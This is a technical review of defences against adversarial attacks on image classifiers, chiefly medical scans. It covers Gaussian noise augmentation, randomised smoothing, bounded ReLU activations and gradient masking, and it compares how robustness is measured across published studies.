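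A 512-by-512 scan has 262,144 dimensions, one per pixel, and ten noisy copies of it cover only ten directions in that space. PGD training also covers more than one direction per image, because it recomputes the attack each time the image is used in training.

The argument about confidence has a similar weakness. In two dimensions, noisy points land at many distances from the original. In a scan, the random variation averages out over the many pixels, and with a sigma of 0.05 practically every noisy copy lies at an L2 distance between 25.5 and 25.7. Training therefore includes almost no examples at the much shorter distances where attacks operate. A change of 0.005 in every pixel, the limit that Han and colleagues used, has an L2 distance of only 2.56.

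### Choosing sigma

Zantedeschi and colleagues suggest a sigma that roughly matches the largest change a person would not notice. They used 0.3 for handwritten digits and 0.05 for small colour photographs. For scans, another starting point is the measured noise. If pixels run from 0 to 1, the signal-to-noise ratios that Vatian and colleagues gave correspond to a sigma of 0.01 to 0.03 for ordinary CT and 0.03 to 0.1 or more for low-dose CT.

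If sigma is too small, the network learns little from the noisy copies because they are nearly identical to the originals. If it is too large, the noise hides what the network should find. Suppose a lesion covers 5 by 5 pixels and differs from its surroundings by 0.06 of the brightness range. Averaging over its 25 pixels reduces the noise fivefold. With a sigma of 0.05, the remaining noise is 0.01 and the lesion stands out. With a sigma of 0.3, the remaining noise is 0.06, as large as the contrast, so the network must partly guess whether to label the image "lesion".

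Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, measured this trade-off on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. They added noise with a sigma of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 to between 0% and 100% of the training images, and trained an 18-layer network ten times for each combination. Clean accuracy stayed fairly stable with a sigma of 0.1, but with 0.3 and 0.5 it fell as the share of noisy training images rose.

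Adding noise to 5% of the training images substantially improved performance on noisy test images, and raising the share above about 10% added little. Networks trained with noise at a sigma of 0.5 did better on very noisy images than a network trained only on clean ones, but Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues found the best balance at 0.1 or 0.3. They tested each network at the same sigma it was trained on, whereas a hospital has less control over the noise in its scans, which changes with the dose and the machine.

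### How closely it imitates scanner noise

A convolutional network trained on independent noise can learn to suppress it by averaging neighbouring pixels. Averaging a 3-by-3 patch cuts the noise's standard deviation to a third. But this may not work on the streaks in real CT images, because averaging leaves a streak unchanged if it shifts all nine pixels by the same amount.

Gaussian noise differs most from real MRI noise in dark areas. With a sigma of 0.05, Gaussian noise gives a black pixel an average brightness of 0, or 0.02 if the program sets negative values to 0. Real MRI noise of the same strength gives it an average brightness of 0.06. To imitate MRI noise more closely, a program can draw two random numbers for each pixel, n₁ and n₂, for the real and imaginary parts of the signal, and replace the pixel's value x with √((x + n₁)² + n₂²).

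Experiments with other kinds of noise suggest that such mismatches matter. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) added noise to a layer of a small network that classifies pictures of clothing. They shaped the noise to resemble the disturbance that a particular image change, such as blur or rotation, causes in that layer. The noise often helped considerably against the change it imitated, but gave little or no protection against most others. Protection carried over in only a few pairs of changes, including Gaussian noise and impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels. They did not test ordinary Gaussian augmentation on blur, rotation and similar changes, but expected it to help little or not at all.

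### Computing time

Drawing random numbers takes almost no time compared with computing a gradient, and the method does not require attacking the network. Zantedeschi and colleagues therefore describe the defence as adding almost no computing time.

With Gaussian augmentation, an update takes as long as in ordinary training if each image receives fresh noise whenever the program uses it. If the program adds ten noisy copies of each image, the network has to process eleven images instead of one. This takes eleven forward and backward passes, as many as PGD training with ten steps. The passes on the noisy copies update the weights, whereas those in PGD's inner loop only improve the attack. The results of Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues suggest that a program can often avoid this extra computation, because adding noise to a tenth of the existing images gave most of the benefit against noise.

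### A test on breast cancer slides

In *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Breast Cancer Deep Learning Systems*, Li and Liu (2023) tested noise training against an attack on medical images. They used 1,547 microscope images of breast tumours, 644 benign and 903 cancerous, from the public BreakHis dataset. Their classifier was DenseNet-121, a 121-layer network pretrained on chest X-rays. They trained one version on the original images and another, with the same settings, on images with Gaussian noise. They then attacked the cancer images in the test set with FGSM, to imitate someone trying to pass a cancer off as benign.

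| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise training |
|---|---|---|
| All, unaltered | 98.72% | 98.08% |
| Cancer only, unaltered | 98.90% | 96.70% |
| Cancer only, under FGSM | 10.99% | 27.47% |

The test set had 91 cancer images and 65 benign ones, so the percentages can be converted to whole numbers of images. Under attack, the ordinary network recognised 10 of the 91 cancers, while the noise-trained network recognised 25 and missed the other 66. The gain of 15 is probably too large to be due to the choice of test images, although it comes from a single network of each kind.

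On unaltered images, the noise-trained network was slightly less accurate overall and missed more cancers. It missed three and raised no false alarms, while the ordinary network missed one and raised one false alarm. Differences of one or two images could easily be chance, but a missed cancer is usually worse than a false alarm.

Li and Liu do not state their sigma or the attack's budget, so readers cannot tell how strong the noise or the attack was. They used only FGSM, which often misses errors that PGD finds. They also do not make clear whether they recomputed the attack for the noise-trained network or reused images computed against the ordinary one. If they reused them, the 27% figure is optimistic, because a white-box attack on the noise-trained network would probably do more damage. They did not try adversarial training, so their experiment does not show whether it works better than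 noise augmentation.

### Noise training against noise and against attacks

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study on the Effect of Training Data Perturbations*, compared Gaussian data augmentation with adversarial training on handwritten digits. They added 20,000 altered images to the 60,000 originals, using either Gaussian noise or FGSM, at 24 strengths from an L2 distance of 0.5 to 12. They trained two networks this way, the small LeNet-5 and the larger AlexNet-8, and tested each trained model on 240,000 noisy digits and 240,000 attacked ones, covering all 24 strengths.

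Noise training raised AlexNet-8's accuracy on noisy digits from just under 90% to nearly 100%. Neither network exceeded 40% on attacked digits at any strength of training noise, but both scored above 80% on them after FGSM training at medium strengths. AlexNet-8 also stayed above 80% on noisy digits at every strength of FGSM training, though its accuracy fell as the training attack grew stronger.

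The comparison favours FGSM training, because the test used the same attack. Wang and colleagues also tested on a fixed set of attacked digits, apparently without recomputing them for each trained network. The 80% is therefore weak evidence of robustness to white-box attacks. The result for noise training is more informative, since those networks failed even on examples that were probably not computed for them. With unchanged training settings, LeNet-5 also sometimes fitted the noisy training set poorly, and its accuracy varied erratically from one noise level to the next.

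Wang and colleagues found that training on noise helps with noise of the same kind but gives only limited protection against attacks. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues also found the benefit for similar noise, and Li and Liu also found limited protection against attacks.

The clothing experiments of Preble and colleagues fit this pattern less well. Gaussian augmentation generally protected better than their own shaped noise against weak and medium attacks, and worse against strong ones. The shaped noise kept accuracy at 57% under PGD with a budget of 0.1, so Gaussian augmentation seems to have given more than slight protection here. PGD adversarial training did better still, at 74%. Gaussian augmentation probably protected more in these experiments because Preble and colleagues also added Gaussian noise during testing. Noise at that stage can mask the change computed by the attacker. It can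 also make an attack look weaker than it is, since the attacker's gradient depends on one draw of noise and the final prediction on another.

### Randomised smoothing: noise and a vote

Randomised smoothing turns noise at prediction time into a guarantee. It takes a trained network, makes many noisy copies of each incoming image and returns the label that the network gives most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change this vote withstands. In the form given in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021), the procedure has four steps:

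1. The program classifies a few noisy copies, for example 10, and notes the most common label.
2. It classifies a larger, fresh set, for example 100, and counts how many copies receive that label.
3. From the count, it calculates a cautious lower limit p for the share of all possible noisy copies that would receive the label.
4. If p is above one half, it returns the label and a certified radius R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise it abstains.

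The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, such as 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90% and 2.33 for 99%. With a sigma of 0.25 and p = 90%, the radius is 0.32. No change to the image with an L2 distance below 0.32 can alter the outcome of the vote, whichever attack produces it.

The proof identifies the network that would be easiest to mislead among those that label a share p of the noisy copies correctly. An attack shifts the image, and the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst case is a network with a flat decision boundary at right angles to the shift, at a distance of σ × Φ⁻¹(p) from the original image. More than half of the cloud remains on the correct side until the shift reaches that boundary. Every other network in this group does at least as well, so the proof requires no knowledge of the network's structure.

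Augmentation alone gives no such assurance, because it may leave small regions close to a scan where the classifier is wrong. In a vote over noisy copies of the scan, the copies outside such a region outnumber those inside it.

Smoothing still depends on augmentation or a substitute, because p is high only if the network classifies noisy images well. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that certified accuracy drops sharply if the network has trained only on clean images. A larger sigma extends the radius but makes the images harder to classify. On ImageNet photographs, Cohen and colleagues obtained 67% clean accuracy with a sigma of 0.25 and 44% with a sigma of 1.

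Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation*, applied smoothing to chest X-rays. Their networks outlined organs by giving each pixel its own label, so each pixel had its own vote. Instead of training on noise, they passed every noisy copy through a denoiser, a separate network that removes noise, which had learned from ordinary photographs. They measured the overlap between the certified outline and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 1:

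| Sigma | Certified radius (L2) | Lungs | Heart | Collarbones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.28 |

Segmentation of large organs stayed accurate under heavy noise but segmentation of thin bones did not, so classifiers that have to find small lesions may also struggle. Laousy and colleagues also tried a network trained on noise with a sigma of 0.25. Without a denoiser, it did slightly better at that sigma than the denoised version, scoring 0.96 for the lungs, but it failed almost completely at a sigma of 1. On unaltered images, its overlap for the lungs was 0.91, compared with 0.97 after ordinary training.

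The guaranteed radii are small. An L2 distance of 0.67, spread evenly over a 512-by-512 X-ray, changes each pixel by 0.0013, about a third of one grey level in an 8-bit image. Han and colleagues' budget of 0.005 per pixel allows a change almost four times as large. Adversarial training can provide evidence of robustness at that larger distance, but not the proof that smoothing provides at the shorter one.

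More noisy copies can enlarge the radius. With an allowed error risk of 0.1%, the radius is no more than 1.5 times sigma even if all 100 copies receive the same label. With 100,000 copies the limit rises to 3.8 times sigma, but the computation is much slower. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time needed to certify 50,000 ImageNet photographs, using up to 100,000 copies of each, at over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, or nearly two minutes per photograph. Unlike the extra computation for adversarial training, this computation would have to be repeated for every scan.

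Medical classifiers can use majority voting without retraining. Ashraf, Siddiqi and Farooq (2024), in *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning*, describe MedRDF, which makes noisy copies of each test image and has an existing diagnostic network label them. It returns the majority label and a score for how far to trust that label. According to their review, MedRDF made networks for COVID-19 images and skin lesions more robust.

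Such a score addresses a gap in the guarantee of randomised smoothing, which certifies only the label, as Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues point out in *CalCErt* (2026). An attack within the radius can still change the network's confidence, which in medicine often determines what happens to the patient next.

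## Bounded ReLU: capping the activations

Bounded ReLU puts a ceiling on the output of each neuron. If x is the sum that a neuron has computed and t is the cut-off, the ordinary and bounded functions are:

- ReLU: f(x) = 0 if x < 0, and x if x ≥ 0.
- Bounded ReLU: f(x) = 0 if x < 0, x if 0 ≤ x < t, and t if x ≥ t.

The cap is meant to keep small changes from building up from layer to layer. It adds one comparison per neuron and requires no extra forward or backward passes.

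### When the cap acts

Consider two neurons in a row, with t = 1. The first multiplies its input by 2, and the second multiplies what it receives by 3. An attacker raises the input by 0.02:

| Input | After the first neuron | After the second, ReLU | After the second, bounded ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 → 0.12 | 0.20 → 0.24 | 0.60 → 0.72 | 0.60 → 0.72 |
| 0.16 → 0.18 | 0.32 → 0.36 | 0.96 → 1.08 | 0.96 → 1.00 |
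| 0.40 → 0.42 | 0.80 → 0.84 | 2.40 → 2.52 | 1.00 → 1.00 |

With an input of 0.10, neither the original nor the altered value reaches the cut-off, and the change grows sixfold to 0.12 with either function. With an input of 0.16, the altered value crosses the cut-off, and the cap trims the change to 0.04. With an input of 0.40, both values are above the cut-off, and the cap removes the change. The cap also removes genuine differences between inputs above 0.17, because they all give the same output.

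### Choosing the cut-off

In *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, Zantedeschi and colleagues advise setting t according to the range of the inputs, and use t = 1 for pixels between 0 and 1. If t is too small, the network loses information. With t = 0.1, all six inputs in the table would give an output of 0.1, which would erase the difference between dark and bright pixels. The cap has no effect when t is too large, so with t = 3 every result in the table would be the same as with ReLU.

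The sums inside a network can have a different range from the pixels. If they are normally distributed, and batch normalisation gives them a mean near 0 and a standard deviation near 1, a cap at 1 affects about 16% of them and a cap at 6 affects about one in a billion. The common variant ReLU6 uses a cap of 6. *Blurs Behave Like Ensembles* (2021) reports inconsistent results from replacing every ReLU in a network with ReLU6, and suggests that so many caps may restrict the network too much. Real sums may therefore be larger than this calculation assumes.

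A cap is best suited to disturbances that produce unusually large values. *Fault-Aware Design and Training to Enhance DNNs Reliability with Zero-Overhead* (2022) proposes ReLU6 as protection against hardware faults. *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection* (2023) uses caps against backdoors, patterns that an attacker plants in the training data to control the network later. These patterns cause large activations. An adversarial example can work without them, through many small changes to sums that stay below the cap.

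### The stability argument

Zantedeschi and colleagues supported the cap with a comparison of two bounds. If an attack changes an image x by δ, the output F of a ReLU network satisfies:

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ ≤ M × ‖δ‖

M is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. The Lipschitz constant of a layer is the largest factor by which it can multiply the size of a change, so M is 2 × 3 = 6 for the two neurons above. For bounded ReLU, they give a different limit:

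‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ ≤ t × ‖**1**‖

Here **1** is a vector of n ones, one for each output, so its L2 norm is √n. The bound holds because a capped output always lies between 0 and t, so it can't change by more than t. This limit does not depend on the weights, whereas M can become very large in a deep network. For example, ten layers with a constant of 3 each give an M of 3¹⁰ = 59,049.

The second bound's weakness is that it does not depend on δ. For the two neurons, a change of 0.02 gives a limit of 0.12 from the first formula and 1 from the second. If the attacker halves the change, the first limit falls to 0.06 but the second stays at 1. The first formula also holds for bounded ReLU, whose slope never exceeds 1, so the cap improves the guarantee only for changes above 1/6, or about 0.17. With a very large M, the second limit is smaller even for tiny changes, but it still allows every output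 to move from 0 to t, which is enough to produce any label.

There is also a problem with the last layer, because Zantedeschi and colleagues define F as the whole classifier, including the softmax. Two lists of probabilities are never more than √2, or about 1.41, apart in the L2 norm, whatever the activation function. For ten classes and t = 1, the new limit is √10, or about 3.16, which is weaker than the √2 limit that every softmax classifier already satisfies. The new limit is more informative if it applies to the last capped layer, but the weights after that layer can then magnify the change before it reaches the logits.

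ReLU and bounded ReLU both have a slope of 1 between 0 and the cut-off t, so a small change in that range passes through at full size. The cap blocks a small change only in neurons that the unaltered image already pushes to t or beyond. Training with the cap may still lead to less sensitive weights, but the stability argument does not show that it will.

### Flattened gradients

Above the cut-off the slope is 0, so no gradient passes through the neuron. This can make an attack fail even though an adversarial example exists.

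Suppose an output above 0.95 from the two neurons means "tumour", and the input is 0.17. The second neuron's sum is 1.02, which the cap reduces to 1. The gradient is then zero, so FGSM with ε = 0.02 leaves the input unchanged and the label stays correct. But lowering the input to 0.15, which is within ε, reduces the output to 0.90 and changes the label. PGD with a random starting point would find this error from about four in ten starts, those below 0.167, where the gradient is not zero.

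The general name for this is gradient masking. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), a defence masks its gradients if they do not usefully point towards the nearest adversarial examples.

Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, showed that a network can appear robust to FGSM only because its gradients are zero. They studied a defence that pushes neurons into the flat parts of their activation functions. Their three-layer network used the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that flattens near 0 and 1. It classified 97.2% of unaltered images correctly and 96.6% under FGSM. For 97.9% of the images, every entry of the gradient was exactly zero, so the attack did not change them. When they computed the gradient on a copy of the network with less steep sigmoids and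 tested the resulting images on the original, accuracy fell to 1.7%.

Zero gradients can arise even without a defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) found that rounding errors produced zero gradients in ordinary networks that read ballot papers, which made standard attacks fail.

Bounded ReLU does not push neurons towards the cap, so it probably flattens fewer gradients than the defence that Brendel and Bethge examined. The risk of flattened gradients is still high enough that a test with FGSM alone is weak evidence of robustness. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists two signs of sound gradients: multi-step attacks do more damage than one-step attacks, and gradient-based attacks do more damage than gradient-free ones.

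### The architecture test on handwritten digits

Zantedeschi and colleagues tested the cap on MNIST's handwritten digits without Gaussian augmentation, against FGSM attacks with ε = 0.1. They compared a plain network of three convolutional layers with a residual network, in which a shortcut carries the output of an early layer past the next few.

| Network | ReLU, accuracy under attack | Bounded ReLU, accuracy under attack |
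|---|---|---|
| Plain | 73.88% | 87.74% |
| Residual | 61.88% | 58.51% |

The cap raised accuracy by 14 points in the plain network and lowered it by 3 in the residual one. Zantedeschi and colleagues concluded that errors accumulating from layer to layer are the main cause of misclassification. The plain network's result fits this explanation, but if it were correct, the cap should have helped the residual network too. They did not explain why it didn't, and continued with only the plain network.

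They also tested each network on adversarial examples computed against the other three. The plain ReLU network scored at least 94.0% on these, 20 points more than on examples computed against its own weights. The same network with the cap scored at least 90.2%, only 2 points more than on its own examples. Knowing the capped network's weights therefore helped the attacker very little. This could mean that the network was more robust, or that flattened gradients had weakened FGSM.

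Results from a stronger attack support the second explanation. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) fooled a network whose only defence was the cap every time, and the changes they needed were on average only about 5% larger than those needed for an undefended network.

### Jumps and steeper slopes

JumpReLU outputs 0 for any sum up to a threshold κ and leaves larger sums unchanged, so it removes weak signals, whereas bounded ReLU limits strong ones. This seems better suited to small perturbations, but a small change in a sum near κ can now cause a much larger change in the output. With κ = 0.07, raising the sum from 0.069 to 0.071 raises the output from 0 to 0.071.

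Unlike bounded ReLU, JumpReLU can replace ReLU in a trained network without retraining. *JumpReLU*, by Erichson, Yao and Mahoney, proposed the function and tested it on CIFAR-10 against seven steps of white-box PGD. In an ordinarily trained wide residual network, it raised accuracy under attack only from 0.4% to 1.0%. In the same network after FGSM adversarial training, it raised accuracy under attack from 60.4% to 67.9% and lowered clean accuracy from 93.7% to 93.0%. PGD could still fool the altered networks with more steps, so part of the gain probably comes from stopping the attack early. Erichson and colleagues also tried bounded ReLU in preliminary tests and reported "poor performance", but gave no figures.

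Borji (2020), in *Harnessing adversarial examples with a surprisingly simple defense*, multiplied the slope of ReLU by up to 100 after training. FGSM then did no damage on handwritten digits. Borji suspected that the steep slopes had made the gradients too large to be useful, and computed adversarial examples on a second network trained to imitate the first. These examples severely reduced the first network's accuracy.

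### Caps combined with adversarial training

Most later work treats the activation function as an addition to adversarial training. An early example is *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), which compared ReLU6 with ReLU in adversarially trained networks on ImageNet photographs. ReLU6 raised accuracy from 30.2% to 39.8% under a small iterative attack, but only from 1.6% to 1.9% under a large one.

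Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*, compared eleven activation functions after PGD training on CIFAR-10. One was HardTanh, which passes values between −1 and 1 and clips everything outside that range. It has a cap like bounded ReLU but also lets some negative values through. They tested with FGSM and a budget of 8/255:

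| Training | ReLU, clean | ReLU, FGSM | HardTanh, clean | HardTanh, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 epochs, fixed learning rate | 77.1% | 68.0% | 72.6% | 58.5% |
| 200 epochs, falling learning rate | 80.9% | 50.7% | 69.2% | 47.6% |
| 100 epochs, 7 PGD steps | 79.4% | 49.9% | 59.2% | 59.1% |
| 100 epochs, 14 PGD steps | 76.7% | 54.9% | 60.3% | 55.0% |
| 100 epochs, 21 PGD steps | 74.4% | 54.4% | 61.1% | 55.2% |

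HardTanh had lower clean accuracy than ReLU in every row, by 4 to 20 points. Under attack, it did worse than ReLU in the runs with more epochs (passes through the training images) and clearly better in only one of the shorter runs. In that run, FGSM lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points, which looks more like a failed attack than a robust network. Dang and colleagues used no stronger attack in this comparison. They concluded that ReLU was usually the best choice.

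Two more recent papers used AutoAttack, a standard combination of several strong attacks, on adversarially trained 18-layer networks for CIFAR-10. In *RCR-AF*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a smooth version of ReLU, (1/α) × ln(1 + exp(αx)), which replaces the sharp corner at 0 with a curve that gets tighter as α increases. They capped the activations by clipping x at ±γ/α, and argued that this limits how complex a function the network can learn. Their best network, with α = 36 and a clip at about ±1.85, scored 51.96% under attack, compared with 49.82% for ReLU. Because they kept γ fixed, every change in α altered both the curve and the clip, so the result does not show which of them helped.

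The follow-up suggests that the smooth curve, rather than the clip, improved robustness. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) used the same smooth function without describing any clip and scored 54.57%, compared with 51.37% for ReLU. A related function reached 54.79%. They found that robustness was highest when the maximum second derivative, which measures how sharply the function bends, was between 4 and 10. For the smooth function this value is α/4, so the best α in the 2025 experiments, 36, gives 9, which is within that range. ReLU's corner bends infinitely sharply, and bounded ReLU has a second such corner at t. If this explanation is right, a hard cap has no advantage over ReLU in this respect, though neither paper tested bounded ReLU. The 2026 results also come from a single training run per setting.

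There is even less evidence on medical classifiers. Vatian and colleagues' 2019 comparison on CT and MRI scans seems to be the only published test of bounded ReLU as a defence for them.

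## How robustness is measured

Studies compare defences using several measures, which can rank the same defences differently. The measures differ in which image changes they cover (none, random changes or the most harmful change) and in whether they are based on wrong labels, distances or misplaced confidence.

### Clean accuracy and AUC

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network labels correctly. It can mislead when one class is much more common than the other. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) tested a breast cancer classifier on 74 mammograms with cancer and 364 without. The classifier correctly labelled 44 of those with cancer and 319 of those without, or 82.9% of the total. A program that labelled every mammogram "no cancer" would score 83.1%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for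 each class, is 73.5% for the classifier and 50% for the program.

The classifier's AUC (also written AUROC) was 0.82. The AUC measures how well the classifier ranks images with cancer above those without. It does not depend on how common the disease is or on the cut-off score above which the classifier reports cancer. However, a hospital has to choose a cut-off, and the AUC does not show how many cancers the classifier misses at that cut-off. An attack that lowered every score by the same amount would leave the AUC at 0.82 but push the scores of many images with cancer below the cut-off.

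Under attack, the AUC can fall far below the 0.5 expected from chance. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) used PGD to attack a network that distinguishes two types of stomach cancer. Its AUC fell from 0.782 to 0.380 at ε = 0.00025, 0.029 at ε = 0.00075 and 0.000 at ε = 0.0015. An AUC of 0.000 means that the network ranks practically every pair of cases, one of each type, in the wrong order.

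A high AUC on altered images can also mean that the attack succeeded. Zhou and colleagues used an image generator to insert or remove signs of cancer, and scored the results against the labels the attacker wanted, so their AUC of 0.94 measures the attack's success.

### Accuracy under attack

To measure accuracy under attack, a researcher runs a named attack on each of N test images and counts the correct labels that remain. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues write this as:

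(1/N) × Σ 1{f(xᵢ + δᵢ) = yᵢ}

Here δᵢ is the change that the attack found for image i, and 1{...} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The result is an upper limit, because a better attack might have found a harmful change where this one failed. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked an undefended 18-layer network for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16/255. Of the photographs the network had labelled correctly before the attack, it still labelled 3.1% correctly after three steps of PGD and none after AutoAttack.

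Measured robustness depends as much on the perturbation budget as on the attack. Under ten steps of PGD, the same network kept 34.9% of its correct labels at 4/255, 6.3% at 8/255 and 0.05% at 16/255. Testing at a single budget can therefore hide a difference between defences. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues found that, on mammograms, their combination of adversarial training and data augmentation beat all the other methods up to an ε of about 8, where its lead disappeared.

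One remedy is to plot accuracy against the perturbation budget ε, starting from clean accuracy at ε = 0. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* summarises accuracy at seven budgets, from 1/255 to 7/255, as the area under this curve. The paper abbreviates this area as "AUC", but it is a different measure from the AUC used for diagnostic performance.

### Attack success rate

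The attack success rate is the share of images on which an attack succeeds, but researchers disagree about which images to include. Zhou and colleagues included only images that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack, and the attack succeeded on 251 of 363 (69.1%). In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) counted every altered image with a wrong label as a success. Suppose a network labels 80 images correctly and 20 wrongly before an attack, and the attack makes it mislabel 20 of the 80 without correcting any of the others. The success rate is 25% by the first definition and 40% by the second. If the attack changed no labels, the rates would be 0% and 20%.

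Curl and colleagues set out to show that an attack's success rate is not enough to measure robustness. They ran seven attacks at five budgets, from 2/255 to 32/255, on seven networks and four collections of medical images, for 3,500 combinations. The success rate had almost no correlation with the L2 distance (0.03) or with two measures of image quality (−0.04 and −0.11). They concluded that attacks with equal success rates can make changes that differ greatly in size and visibility, so studies should report size and visibility as well.

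The recommendation is sound, but the near-zero correlations probably have a simpler cause. The networks were trained on everyday photographs, and Curl and colleagues did not retrain them on medical images. They would therefore mislabel most scans even without an attack, and the study's definition counts those errors as successful attacks. This would explain why a budget 16 times larger raised the black-box success rate on convolutional networks only from 75.5% to 79.0%.

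In networks trained for the task, an attack's success rate depends heavily on its perturbation budget. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues attacked a classifier of kidney cancer types on 450 image tiles. PGD succeeded on 14.4%, 34.7% and 50.2% of them at the same three budgets as before. At the largest budget, an attack that uses no gradients succeeded on only 24.0%. A success rate is therefore of little use for judging a defence unless the attack, budget and denominator are reported with it.

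### The smallest change that misleads the network

Instead of fixing a budget, a researcher can measure how large a change each image needs. In *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, Zantedeschi and colleagues defined robustness as the average of this change relative to the size of the image:

ρ = average of ‖δ‖₂ / ‖x‖₂

Robustness was measured by increasing an FGSM attack in small steps until the label changed, then dividing the size of the change by the image's L2 norm. For the three-pixel image (0.50, 0.20, 0.80), whose L2 norm is 0.96, a change of 0.05 gives a ratio of 5.2%. The same change gives a higher ratio in a dark MRI slice than in a bright X-ray, so ratios from different kinds of scan are not directly comparable.

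The measure of robustness is the distance to the nearest error, which is the size of the smallest change to an image that makes the network misclassify it. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) note in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that computing this distance exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient for every network. They used PGD and recorded the nearest error it found. The true distance may be shorter, and FGSM can overestimate it by more because it follows a single direction.

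An average distance can also hide images that are easy to attack. Suppose that for one network, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.2 for each of ten scans. For another network, it is at 0.05 for nine scans and 1.55 for the tenth, so the average is also 0.2. If attacks are limited to a distance of 0.1, the first network withstands them on all ten scans and the second on only one.

Accuracy under the best possible attack at a given ε is the share of images whose nearest error is farther away than ε. The area under the curve of accuracy against ε is therefore the average distance to the nearest error. The curve contains more information than this average because it also shows how the distances vary between images.

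### Distance to the nearest training image

Zantedeschi and colleagues also measured how far adversarial examples lie from the training data. For each example made with the smallest change that fooled the classifier, they measured the L2 distance to the closest training image, then averaged these distances. They took a larger average as a sign of robustness, because the attack had to move the image further from the training data. They suggested that this distance might also help detect attacks.

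The difficulty is that an unaltered test image already lies some distance from every training image. If it is 8 from one of them and the attack moves it by 0.5, the new distance must be between 7.5 and 8.5, whatever the defence.

Scanner noise makes this worse because independent noise with a sigma of 0.05 puts two otherwise identical 512-by-512 scans about 36 apart in Euclidean distance, while an attack that changes every pixel by 0.005 moves a scan by only 2.56. The measure can also fall simply because the training set contains neighbouring slices from the same patient.

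### Loss sensitivity

Loss sensitivity measures how steeply the loss rises around the unaltered images. Zantedeschi and colleagues computed it as the average L2 norm of the gradient with respect to the pixels:

ℓ = (1/N) × Σ ‖∂L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ)/∂xᵢ‖₂

A lower value means a smoother loss. Computing this measure requires only one gradient per image and no attack, but it describes only the effect of very small changes to the image, and saturated neurons can make it zero even if an adversarial example lies nearby.

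Loss sensitivity also depends on confidence. The three-pixel classifier with weights (0.8, −0.5, 0.3) gave the tumour image a score of 0.53 and a tumour probability of 63%. Its loss sensitivity is 0.37, and the nearest error lies at an L2 distance of 0.54. Multiplying all the weights by ten raises the score to 5.3 and the probability to 99.5%. This added confidence lowers the loss sensitivity to 0.05, which makes the classifier look seven times smoother, even though every image keeps its label and the nearest error is still at a distance of 0.54.

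### Probabilistic robustness

Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a prediction stays correct when the image is perturbed at random. For an image x with correct label y, it is:

PR(x) = probability that f(x + δ) = y, with δ drawn from a chosen distribution

A researcher estimates robustness to random changes by classifying many altered copies of an image and counting the correct labels. This estimate cannot exclude rare errors. Even if the classifier labels 1,000 out of 1,000 copies correctly, the true error rate could be as high as 0.3% at the 95% confidence level.

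*Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies this measure to PathMNIST, a public collection of 107,180 bowel tissue images in nine classes. It replaces pixel noise with changes that a microscope or camera might cause. An 18-layer network classified 90.7% of clean images correctly, but its probabilistic robustness was 77.0% for changes in colour saturation, 66.0% for defocus and 40.2% for motion blur. A 50-layer network was more accurate on clean images and more robust to defocus (72.3%), but barely more robust to motion blur (40.7%).

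These percentages are not directly comparable with clean accuracy because the study follows the *PRBench* protocol (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which measures probabilistic robustness only on images that the network first labels correctly. The 40.2% figure corresponds to about 36% of all test images. The study also does not report the strength of the blur, so it does not show how often a laboratory would see such errors.

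The choice of distribution can change the result completely. Wang and colleagues tested one undefended CIFAR-10 network with four kinds of change, all within an L-infinity budget of 16/255:

| Changes to the image | Correct labels kept |
|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 97.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 95.3% |
| Noise optimised to cause errors | 76.3% |
| AutoAttack | 0.0% |

The third row comes from a program trained to find the most harmful distribution it could, using a mixture of several Gaussians. This is useful when nobody knows what noise to expect. The lowest probability over all the permitted distributions provably lies between accuracy under the worst attack and probabilistic robustness for any one of those distributions.

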